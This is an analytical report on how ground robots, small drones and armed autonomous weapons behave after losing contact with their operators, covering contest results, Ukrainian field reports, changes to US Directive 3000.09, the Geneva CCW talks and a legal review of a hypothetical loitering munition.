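The teams dropped fewer relays than they carried. Carnegie Mellon University's robots could each carry up to ten, according to AFCEA, a defence electronics association. CERBERUS took eight into the deciding run and dropped three. Its supervisor, who had to choose each spot by hand, was too busy with other robots and incoming reports to place more. Relays also seemed less urgent because the robots were reliable enough out of contact. CSIRO Data61 had a similar experience in an earlier round. *Heterogeneous Ground and Air Platforms, Homogeneous Sensing* (2021) reports that most data travelled through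 the robots' own radios or arrived when the robots came back.

CSIRO Data61 had software that could drop relays automatically, which would save the supervisor work, but chose not to use it in the contest because a relay in the wrong place could block a narrow tunnel. *System for multi-robotic exploration of underground environments* (2021) describes a CTU-CRAS-NORLAB robot that snapped off all its relays when it turned too close to an obstacle. The relays stuck out at the back, and engineers had not added them to the software's model of the robot's shape.

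CERBERUS also used a wheeled robot that unrolled up to 300 metres of optical fibre and parked where the three parts of the course met, to serve as a radio mast for the others. A jammer can't block a fibre, but the cable limits how far the robot can go, and other vehicles can cut it. In war, an enemy could work out a robot's route from its relays, since each one transmits.

### Carrying on and reporting later

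A robot that continues its task out of contact stores each finding with its position and needs a rule for when to bring the findings back. CERBERUS used a time-based rule. CSIRO Data61's robots returned once they had gathered a significant amount of new information, and a group of robots could choose which one would return. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022), which used the same system in 16 missions, also lists low battery as a reason to return.

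A robot that loses radio contact may break down before it can send its data. *An Addendum to NeBula* (2025) reports that one of CoSTAR's four-legged robots lost contact ten minutes into a run and fell 80 seconds later with 22 reports unsent. Another robot later came close enough to collect data from it and relayed ten of the reports to the base station.

A simple calculation shows how often a robot should return. Suppose each return takes *C* minutes away from searching, and the robot comes back after every *T* minutes of work. It gives up a share of about *C* ÷ *T* of its time. If it falls once every *M* minutes on average, a fall loses about half an interval's findings, a share of *T* ÷ 2*M*. The total is smallest when

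*T* = √(2*CM*)

CSIRO Data61's four-legged robots fell four times in the final's three runs, after roughly 10, 8, 22 and 40 minutes, or 20 minutes on average. If a return takes four minutes, the best interval between returns is √(2 × 4 × 20), or about 13 minutes. Four falls are too few for a precise figure, but the result is at the top of the range that CERBERUS chose for its own robots. By the same formula, a robot that fell half as often should stay out about 40% longer.

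Collecting data from fallen robots can make up for some of these losses. Both of CSIRO Data61's four-legged robots fell during the deciding run. One had already picked up part of the other's data and carried it back into range. In the last minutes, a tracked robot got close enough to the second fallen robot to make contact, and the team scored its final point with 25 seconds left. Of the 27 objects the team's robots detected, only one failed to score because the data arrived too late.

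The supervisor could also help before contact was lost. In both practice runs, a robot out of contact fell on the same railway tracks. For the deciding run, the supervisor gave the area leading to the tracks a low priority, and the robot that went that way stayed off the tracks.

### Small drones indoors

Walls and bends can also disrupt radio contact with small drones. The DECISIVE handbook by Norton and colleagues includes a test of radio range inside buildings. The drone stays in one place while the operator carries the controller to a series of positions, each with one more wall or floor between the controller and the drone. At each position, the operator checks the video and controls, then tries to make the drone take off, manoeuvre and land. The handbook's jamming tests are also suitable for indoor drones.

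In the handbook's sample results, one drone worked through two plasterboard walls but not through a single concrete floor. Another still flew with four floors between it and the operator, but with three floors in the way its video arrived 2.5 seconds late. At a cautious 1 metre a second, that drone would be 2.5 metres from where the operator saw it, more than the width of most corridors. Heartbeats would show a working link even though the operator could not steer safely.

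The test finds where contact fails but does not show how the drone responds, because the operator flies only from positions where the link already works. Testers could also record the response by flying the drone past the last position where the link works.

Another DECISIVE test is relevant to whether a drone should land when it loses contact. Three sample drones lasted 9, 30 and 29 minutes while hovering and watching, but 182, 315 and 222 minutes after landing. A drone that lands can therefore wait roughly 8 to 20 times as long for its link to return. But it may not be able to take off again, since many drones will not start on a slope or close to an obstacle. Norton and colleagues test take-off from surfaces tilted by up to 10 degrees, under a ceiling 1.2 metres up and 0.6 metres from a wall. A drone that fails those tests should probably not land by itself in rubble.

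### Military ground robots in the field

The contest and DECISIVE results come from controlled tests, but most of the evidence on military ground robots in 2025 and 2026 comes from field reports. Nobody controlled the conditions, and the robot's maker or the unit using it often supplied the facts.

The effect of a lost link depends on the operator's job. Ukrainian soldiers have mainly driven their Lancers remotely in combat zones, because the vehicles' autonomy can't yet recognise unexpected enemy forces and react to them, according to The Next Web. A Lancer that loses its link there has therefore usually lost its driver. Adding a Starlink satellite antenna made the vehicles useful in operations, but it also makes them depend on a single service, so a trial should include a run with Starlink switched off.

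Other robots drive themselves. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*, reports that a robot drove itself almost 20 kilometres along a route that troops had scanned beforehand. This left its crew free to watch for mines and Russian drones. If the link failed, such a robot might well stay on its route, but its crew could no longer watch for hazards, so it could drive into a crater or a mine that appeared after the scan. Soldiers can also program routes into the ULTRA, but they have full oversight of it only while it is connected.

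The longest reported drive lasted 17 hours on a front-line route, according to the Ukrainian manufacturer Tencore. Katola (2026), in *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route*, relays the company's claim that this was the first operation of its kind in the world. In an interview published in November, Tencore had called its first such combat mission only "maybe" the first. If the 17-hour figure is right, it is good evidence of endurance. Counting the drive as a lost-link result would also require a record of when the robots had contact and what they did without it.

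Armed robots are harder still to judge. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, reports that Russian drones defeated the attack. Investigators would need the wrecks or video from above to tell whether drones destroyed a robot or jamming stopped it. Such missions are also a small part of the total. In *Ukraine's Tencore says UGVs used in “small numbers” in combat roles* (Rozouvan, 2026), Tencore says that very few of its robots fight, compared with those that carry supplies.

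The supply runs could provide the sample size that controlled tests lack. Ukraine's ground robots carried out 31,398 missions in October 2026, according to *Ukrainian combat robot gets stuck in mud near Russian border* (Mukhina, 2026). If one mission in a hundred lost its link, that month produced more than 300 cases, about as many as a test team would need to show that a fallback fails less than 1% of the time. As with drones, units would have to log every lost link, and they should also note any help the robot got. The robot in Mukhina's headline went back to work only because two passing cyclists pulled it out with a rope, and a log that recorded only completed missions would omit their help.

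## Legal review and policy for weapons that lose contact

An armed drone may be lawful while an operator picks its targets but much harder to justify once it picks them itself. If a drone starts picking its own targets when it loses its link, a legal review that considers only the connected drone is incomplete. The lawyers who carry out these reviews depend on testers to find out what the weapon does after it loses contact.

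### The duty to review new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires each member state to determine, when it studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. In practice the review covers the weapon's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse. Losing the link is part of normal use for a drone built to fight near jammers, so the reviewer can't treat it as a rare accident.

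The treaty lets each state choose its own review method and does not require it to publish the result. Sweden and the United Kingdom have standing arrangements for reviews, but many member states have no publicly known procedure. Australia has held expert meetings on how to review autonomous weapons and submitted a paper about them to United Nations talks, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. Because most reviews stay secret, outsiders can rarely find out whether a reviewer considered a lost link.

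The United States never ratified the protocol, so Article 36 does not bind it as treaty law. Its duty to review weapons comes from Department of Defense directives, which the department can rewrite without asking Congress. Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, calls for legal reviews whenever the armed forces intend to acquire or modify such a weapon. The reviews must cover all applicable domestic and international law, especially the law of war. Most autonomous weapons need a preliminary legal review before formal development and a completed one before they enter service.

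### When a lost link changes the legal category

Under the US definitions, a drone is a semi-autonomous weapon if an operator watches its video and chooses which truck it attacks. If the drone may choose another truck after losing its link, it is an autonomous weapon, even though the hardware is the same.

The Department of Defense exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review only if they have no mode intended for autonomous operation. A drone that spends even 1% of its flying time in such a mode therefore loses the exemption. Unless another exemption applies, it needs approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are among the three both times.

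Approving a type of target before the link fails doesn't count as selecting a target. If the operator approves "any launcher of this type" and the drone later finds one, the drone has selected the target. A "specific target group" can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a particular model.

The 2023 directive also introduced an exemption for supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels against objects such as incoming drones. For example, a ship's gun might open fire by itself while an operator ashore can stop it. The weapon has to be designed so that operators can intervene before damage becomes unacceptable, but the operator cannot intervene once the ship loses its link. The directive does not specify whether the gun still counts as supervised at that point. A cautious reviewer would require either senior approval for the disconnected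 gun or a lock that engages when the link fails. However, the lock would stop the gun from defending the ship against an enemy who jams the link before attacking.

### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The Department of Defense's original 2012 directive had a rule specifically about lost links, which the 2023 version dropped.

| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms | Must not select and engage new targets after "degraded or lost communications" | No equivalent sentence |
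| Weapons with both kinds of mode | Not mentioned | Need senior approval unless an exemption applies |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other constraints |
| If the weapon can't meet those limits | End the engagement or "seek" operator input | End the engagement or "obtain" operator input |
| Waiver for urgent military need | Cannot remove the legal review | No such exception |

The 2012 rule was easy to test. An engineer could cut the link, put a new target in front of the weapon, and fail the weapon if it attacked. However, senior officials could still approve a weapon that fell outside the rule. The rule applied to weapons "onboard or integrated with" an uncrewed platform, which leaves some doubt about whether it covered a munition that is itself the aircraft.

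Both the 2012 and 2023 texts require senior officials to review a weapon meant to choose new targets after losing its link. They differ on weapons that do so by mistake. The 2012 text required engineers to design the weapon so that this would not happen. Under the 2023 text, the exemption from review depends on what the weapon is intended to do, and unintended attacks after a lost link count as failures that engineers must reduce to an acceptable level. Testers therefore no longer have a clear pass mark and must ask someone how many such attacks are acceptable. The Pentagon's 2021 safety guide still contains a rule similar to the 2012 one, but as guidance.

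The change from "seek" to "obtain" makes the 2023 text stricter in one respect. A weapon that has run out of time must now receive an answer before it continues, whereas the 2012 wording arguably allowed it to continue after sending a request that nobody received.

The waiver leaves in place the armed services' separate duty to conduct legal reviews, which appears in another part of the directive. It covers the senior review, including the requirement that the reviewing officials confirm that lawyers have finished their work.

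Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, discussed the revision in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*. Among the changes he picked out, the new limit on area makes the policy stricter for a weapon out of contact, while the softer standard of proof makes it looser. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new definition of an autonomous weapon drops the word "human" before "operator" but defines an operator as a person, so this seems to change little. It also pointed out that jamming and degraded communications remain on the list of possible causes of failure.

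Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense thought the revision clarified the approval process, with a flow chart and a new working group, without imposing major new limits. This seems right for lost links too, though the revision dropped the one explicit prohibition.

### When a software update needs new tests

The directive defines an operating state as one or more variables that reflect the system's status. A state transition matrix records which states can lead to which others. The table shows a simple matrix for a semi-autonomous drone.

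| From | To connected, searching | To connected, attacking | To cut off, searching | To cut off, attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected, searching | – | Operator approves a target | Link fails | Never |
| Connected, attacking | Operator cancels | – | Never | Link fails |
| Cut off, searching | Link returns | Never | – | **Never** |
| Cut off, attacking | Never | Link returns | Deadline passes | – |

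If an update changes the entry in bold from "never" to "software finds a target", the drone becomes an autonomous weapon, even though it still has the same four states.

After a software change, testers must look for new operating states. Under the Department of Defense's directive, they must also give each new or revised state "appropriate and tailored" extra testing, as directed by DOT&E, and may have to retest the whole system if the matrix changes. They must compare the matrices before and after each update, because counting states alone would reveal nothing new in this drone.

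The 2012 wording required testing of each new state, and only the test of the whole system depended on DOT&E. The 2023 wording gives DOT&E discretion over both. The office can now skip pointless tests after small updates, but someone there has to recognise which small updates matter.

For tailored testing of this drone, testers would cut the link while it searches and show it approved targets, unapproved targets and civilian vehicles. The update would also need a legal review and, unless an exemption applied, senior approval. Commanders need specific approval to modify or use weapons outside the exemptions, so a unit in the field can't avoid these requirements by switching on a setting that was already installed.

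### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, directed the Pentagon to update directive 3000.09. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had 90 days to do so, until about 3 September.

Within ten days, Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter that a rapid update could endanger American troops and allies (Gallego, 2026). He asked what the Pentagon would do to reduce the risks if the new text sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force. The existing protections he listed included limits on where a weapon can operate and the ability to end its use.

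The Office of Senator Gallego (2026) described six questions, with answers due by 26 June. One was how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons from attacking American troops. Another was whether an enemy might deliberately cause an accident with such a weapon so that allies would withdraw basing or overflight rights. Jamming would be an obvious way to try this against a weapon that chooses its own targets after losing its link.

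The 90 days applied only to rewriting the policy, so a fast rewrite need not shorten any weapon trial. Gallego's concern is still reasonable, because changing a few words can change what testers have to show in every later trial, as the missing sentence on lost communications did.

The 2023 text of the directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which a person can exercise by deciding where and when to launch an autonomous weapon, even if they have no contact with it afterward. It does not require a human operator to stay in the loop, although a Defense Department official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop".

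In July, Tan argued that the directive's definitions needed to be updated but not overhauled. The same month, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported a parallel effort in Congress. Statutory rules would bind the Pentagon even if it rewrote its directive again.

No new version seems to have become public by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished a version without releasing it. A new version could restore the 2012 sentence with little downside, since senior officials could still approve an exception.

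### The Geneva talks

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years, more recently in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). On 4 September 2026, the group agreed by consensus on a list of elements for a possible international instrument.

According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the list characterizes a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technological components that together are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by a human operator. The word "capable" could matter a great deal for a fallback mode. The US exemption depends on what a weapon is intended to do, but a drone with locked target-selection software might be capable of selecting targets even if nobody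 intends to unlock it.

According to the post on EJIL: Talk!, the final wording might also require an Article 36 review of a networked sensor that happens to supply data for one attack. Earlier drafts covered only components that were functionally integrated with the weapon, but the final wording refers to components "operating together", which may include such a sensor. The post expresses doubt that governments intended this.

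The way a drone team divides its jobs can also change in flight. If one drone finds a target, a second checks it and a third attacks, a lost link may force the third to do all three jobs. A team can split in too many ways for a reviewer to examine each as a separate weapon. A workable review would examine the rules for dividing these jobs and test what happens when the checking drone drops out.

An earlier draft, the *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems, included measures that suit weapons out of contact. Under the draft, states should limit a weapon's target types, duration, area and number of engagements. They should also ensure that people can deactivate it in time "and/or" that it can destroy or deactivate itself. The "and/or" matters because only the second option works without a link. The draft also called for reviews of modifications that significantly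 affect how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets.

Some of these measures may have been dropped. At a preparatory meeting in September, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. Human Rights Watch also wrote in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the result did not reflect all the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

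Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that at a meeting in Geneva on 21 November, the treaty's members gave the experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draw up an international instrument. They postponed deciding whether it would be legally binding. Decisions need consensus, so opposition from the United States, Russia and others blocked a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating one.

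Russia argues that existing law already covers these weapons and that each state should choose its own form of human control. Austria warned in September that many different national approaches could undermine the law. Under Russia's position, one state could lock every weapon that loses contact while another let its weapons search for targets for hours, and both could claim to have kept human control.

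The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants binding rules, a position it repeated during the conference in *Autonomous weapons* (2026). In a working paper for the experts' last session, the ICRC (2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and limiting the rest to targets that are military "by nature". A missile launcher meets that test, but a house does not, because it is a lawful target only while soldiers use it. The soldiers may leave during an outage without the weapon detecting the change. The limit would therefore rule out many of the targets whose status can change while the operator is cut off, though not all, since a launcher's crew can still surrender.

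None of this has created new binding rules yet, so until at least 2028, Article 36 reviewers will probably have to apply the existing law of war to weapons that lose contact with their operators.

### A loitering munition under review

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles an area until it has a target, then dives into the target. In one hypothetical design, an operator approves each target by video. If the link fails during a dive, the munition completes the attack. If the link fails earlier, the munition searches a square five kilometres across for up to 20 minutes and may attack any vehicle that its software classifies as a missile launcher. If it finds none, it disarms and crashes at an empty spot chosen beforehand.

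A lawyer would first ask whether the weapon can be aimed at a military target and its effects contained. The duties that people normally carry out for each attack are harder to review. Nobody can perform them while contact is lost, so the lawyer has to ask whether a commander could perform them before launch, and with what information.

| Duty | Test evidence needed with the link cut |
|---|---|
| Distinction: attack only military targets | Error rates for each type of civilian vehicle, by day, at night and in smoke; responses to decoys, ambulances and surrendering crews |
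| Proportionality: no civilian harm excessive to the expected military advantage | Blast radius; miss distance without GPS; how often the munition detects people near the target and breaks off |
| Precautions: take feasible steps to verify targets and reduce harm | How long real outages last; whether the munition holds the right area, deadline and list of protected sites |
| Cancelling the attack | The last moment at which an abort works; what the munition can detect for itself; how often it fails to disarm |

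Accuracy figures alone aren't enough to judge whether a weapon can meet the legal requirement of distinction between military targets and civilian objects. Suppose the software recognises 95% of launchers and mistakes 1% of civilian trucks for launchers. If the search area holds two launchers and 100 trucks, the software will accept an average of 1.9 launchers and one truck as targets, so about a third of the vehicles it accepts will be civilian. With only five trucks in the area, that share falls below 3%. The munition could therefore be defensible in a desert but not near a motorway, where there are more civilian vehicles.

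The result is worse if the launchers drive away during the outage. A munition that inspects all 100 trucks would then have a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of accepting at least one as a target, assuming independent errors. Testers therefore need runs with no valid target in the area, because a demonstration that always includes a launcher would not reveal this problem. Showing that the error rate is below 1% takes about 300 varied civilian vehicles without a mistake, and 300 passes over the same truck would not be enough.

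For proportionality, the age of the operator's information matters most. If the warhead endangers people within 30 metres, someone walking at 1.4 metres a second can get from the edge of the danger area to the target in 21 seconds, and a car at 50 km/h can do so in about two. Even clear video from before the outage therefore soon stops being evidence that nobody is near the target. Unless tests show that the munition can detect people and break off the attack, the commander can rely only on facts that change slowly, such as whether civilians have left the district.

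The evidence on precautions should include records of real outages. On the example link described earlier, where outages average 12.5 seconds, more than 99% end within a minute. A munition with 20 minutes of fuel could wait that long, so it would be hard to argue that letting it hunt immediately was necessary. Under steady jamming, however, the link may not return, and waiting for it would end the mission. A lawyer might therefore accept the fallback mode only after a minimum wait.

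The lawyer also needs proof that the munition has stored the limits meant for this flight. The Reaper lost on 6 May 2017 followed an old stored plan that its crew thought they had replaced. The same mistake could send this munition to search the previous day's area, where civilians may have returned. It would be sensible to approve the munition only on condition that its stored area and deadline are read back before launch.

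Cancelling an attack has to work even during the munition's dive. If a dive lasts 15 seconds and the munition needs three seconds to steer away, an abort must arrive in the first 12. The same example link fails with a probability of 2% each second, so 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22%, of dives that begin with a working link will lose it in that time. Testers should cut the link at different points throughout the dive, send an abort each time and record where the munition lands, because an abort that saves a truck is no use if the warhead hits a village.

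On this evidence, a lawyer could probably approve letting the weapon complete a dive at a target the operator had just chosen. The 20-minute search is much harder to approve. A lawyer might approve it for a mapped area with few civilian vehicles and recent evidence of launchers, provided the search mode is locked everywhere else. The people who plan each mission must be told these conditions, and the approval should name the software version used in the tests.

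### An attack that nobody can call off

The argument for allowing such attacks starts with older weapons. Nobody can recall an artillery shell after firing it, yet the law of war does not ban shells on that ground. The Department of Defense also counts some "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous, if crews use them in a way that makes it likely that only the chosen targets are in view when the missile starts searching.

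Additional Protocol I requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. A defender of the munition can argue that this duty depends on what people know and can feasibly do. If the link has failed, the operator learns nothing new and can't stop the attack, so the commander should be judged on the decision to launch, given the information available at the time. The defender can add that a munition that breaks off its attack when it detects people nearby may do less harm than a shell.

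Critics can answer that a shell lands within minutes at a place somebody chose, whereas the imagined munition may attack 20 minutes later and hit a vehicle that no person has seen. It is hard to identify anyone who weighed the harm to the vehicle's passengers against the value of the target. The defence also gives attackers a perverse incentive to use weapons with less contact, because less can then "become apparent" to the operator. If a commander could have used a weapon with a more reliable link, choosing one that is likely to lose contact may itself breach the duty to take precautions.

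Much of this disagreement depends on what counts as the attack. If each dive is a separate attack, somebody has to judge each one, and nobody can do that after the link is lost. Treating the launch as the attack is more workable, but it demands a lot of the commander, who has to judge beforehand everything the munition might do in its area for the whole 20 minutes and be satisfied about every vehicle likely to enter before the deadline.

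The law can allow weapons that nobody supervises, as it does with some mines, but it imposes conditions. The CCW's rules require some types of mine to destroy or deactivate themselves after a set time, because a mine can't detect that the fighting has ended or moved elsewhere. A loitering munition needs similar limits, but over a much shorter time.

A rule that every attack must remain recallable until impact seems hard to defend, because it would also outlaw most artillery. But artillery is a poor precedent for a long search. The case for legality weakens as more time passes since a person last checked the target, and it weakens further if no person ever chose that target. A commander can foresee nearly everything that matters during the munition's 15-second dive, but its 20-minute search requires either an area where very little can change or a munition that tests have shown to detect changes.
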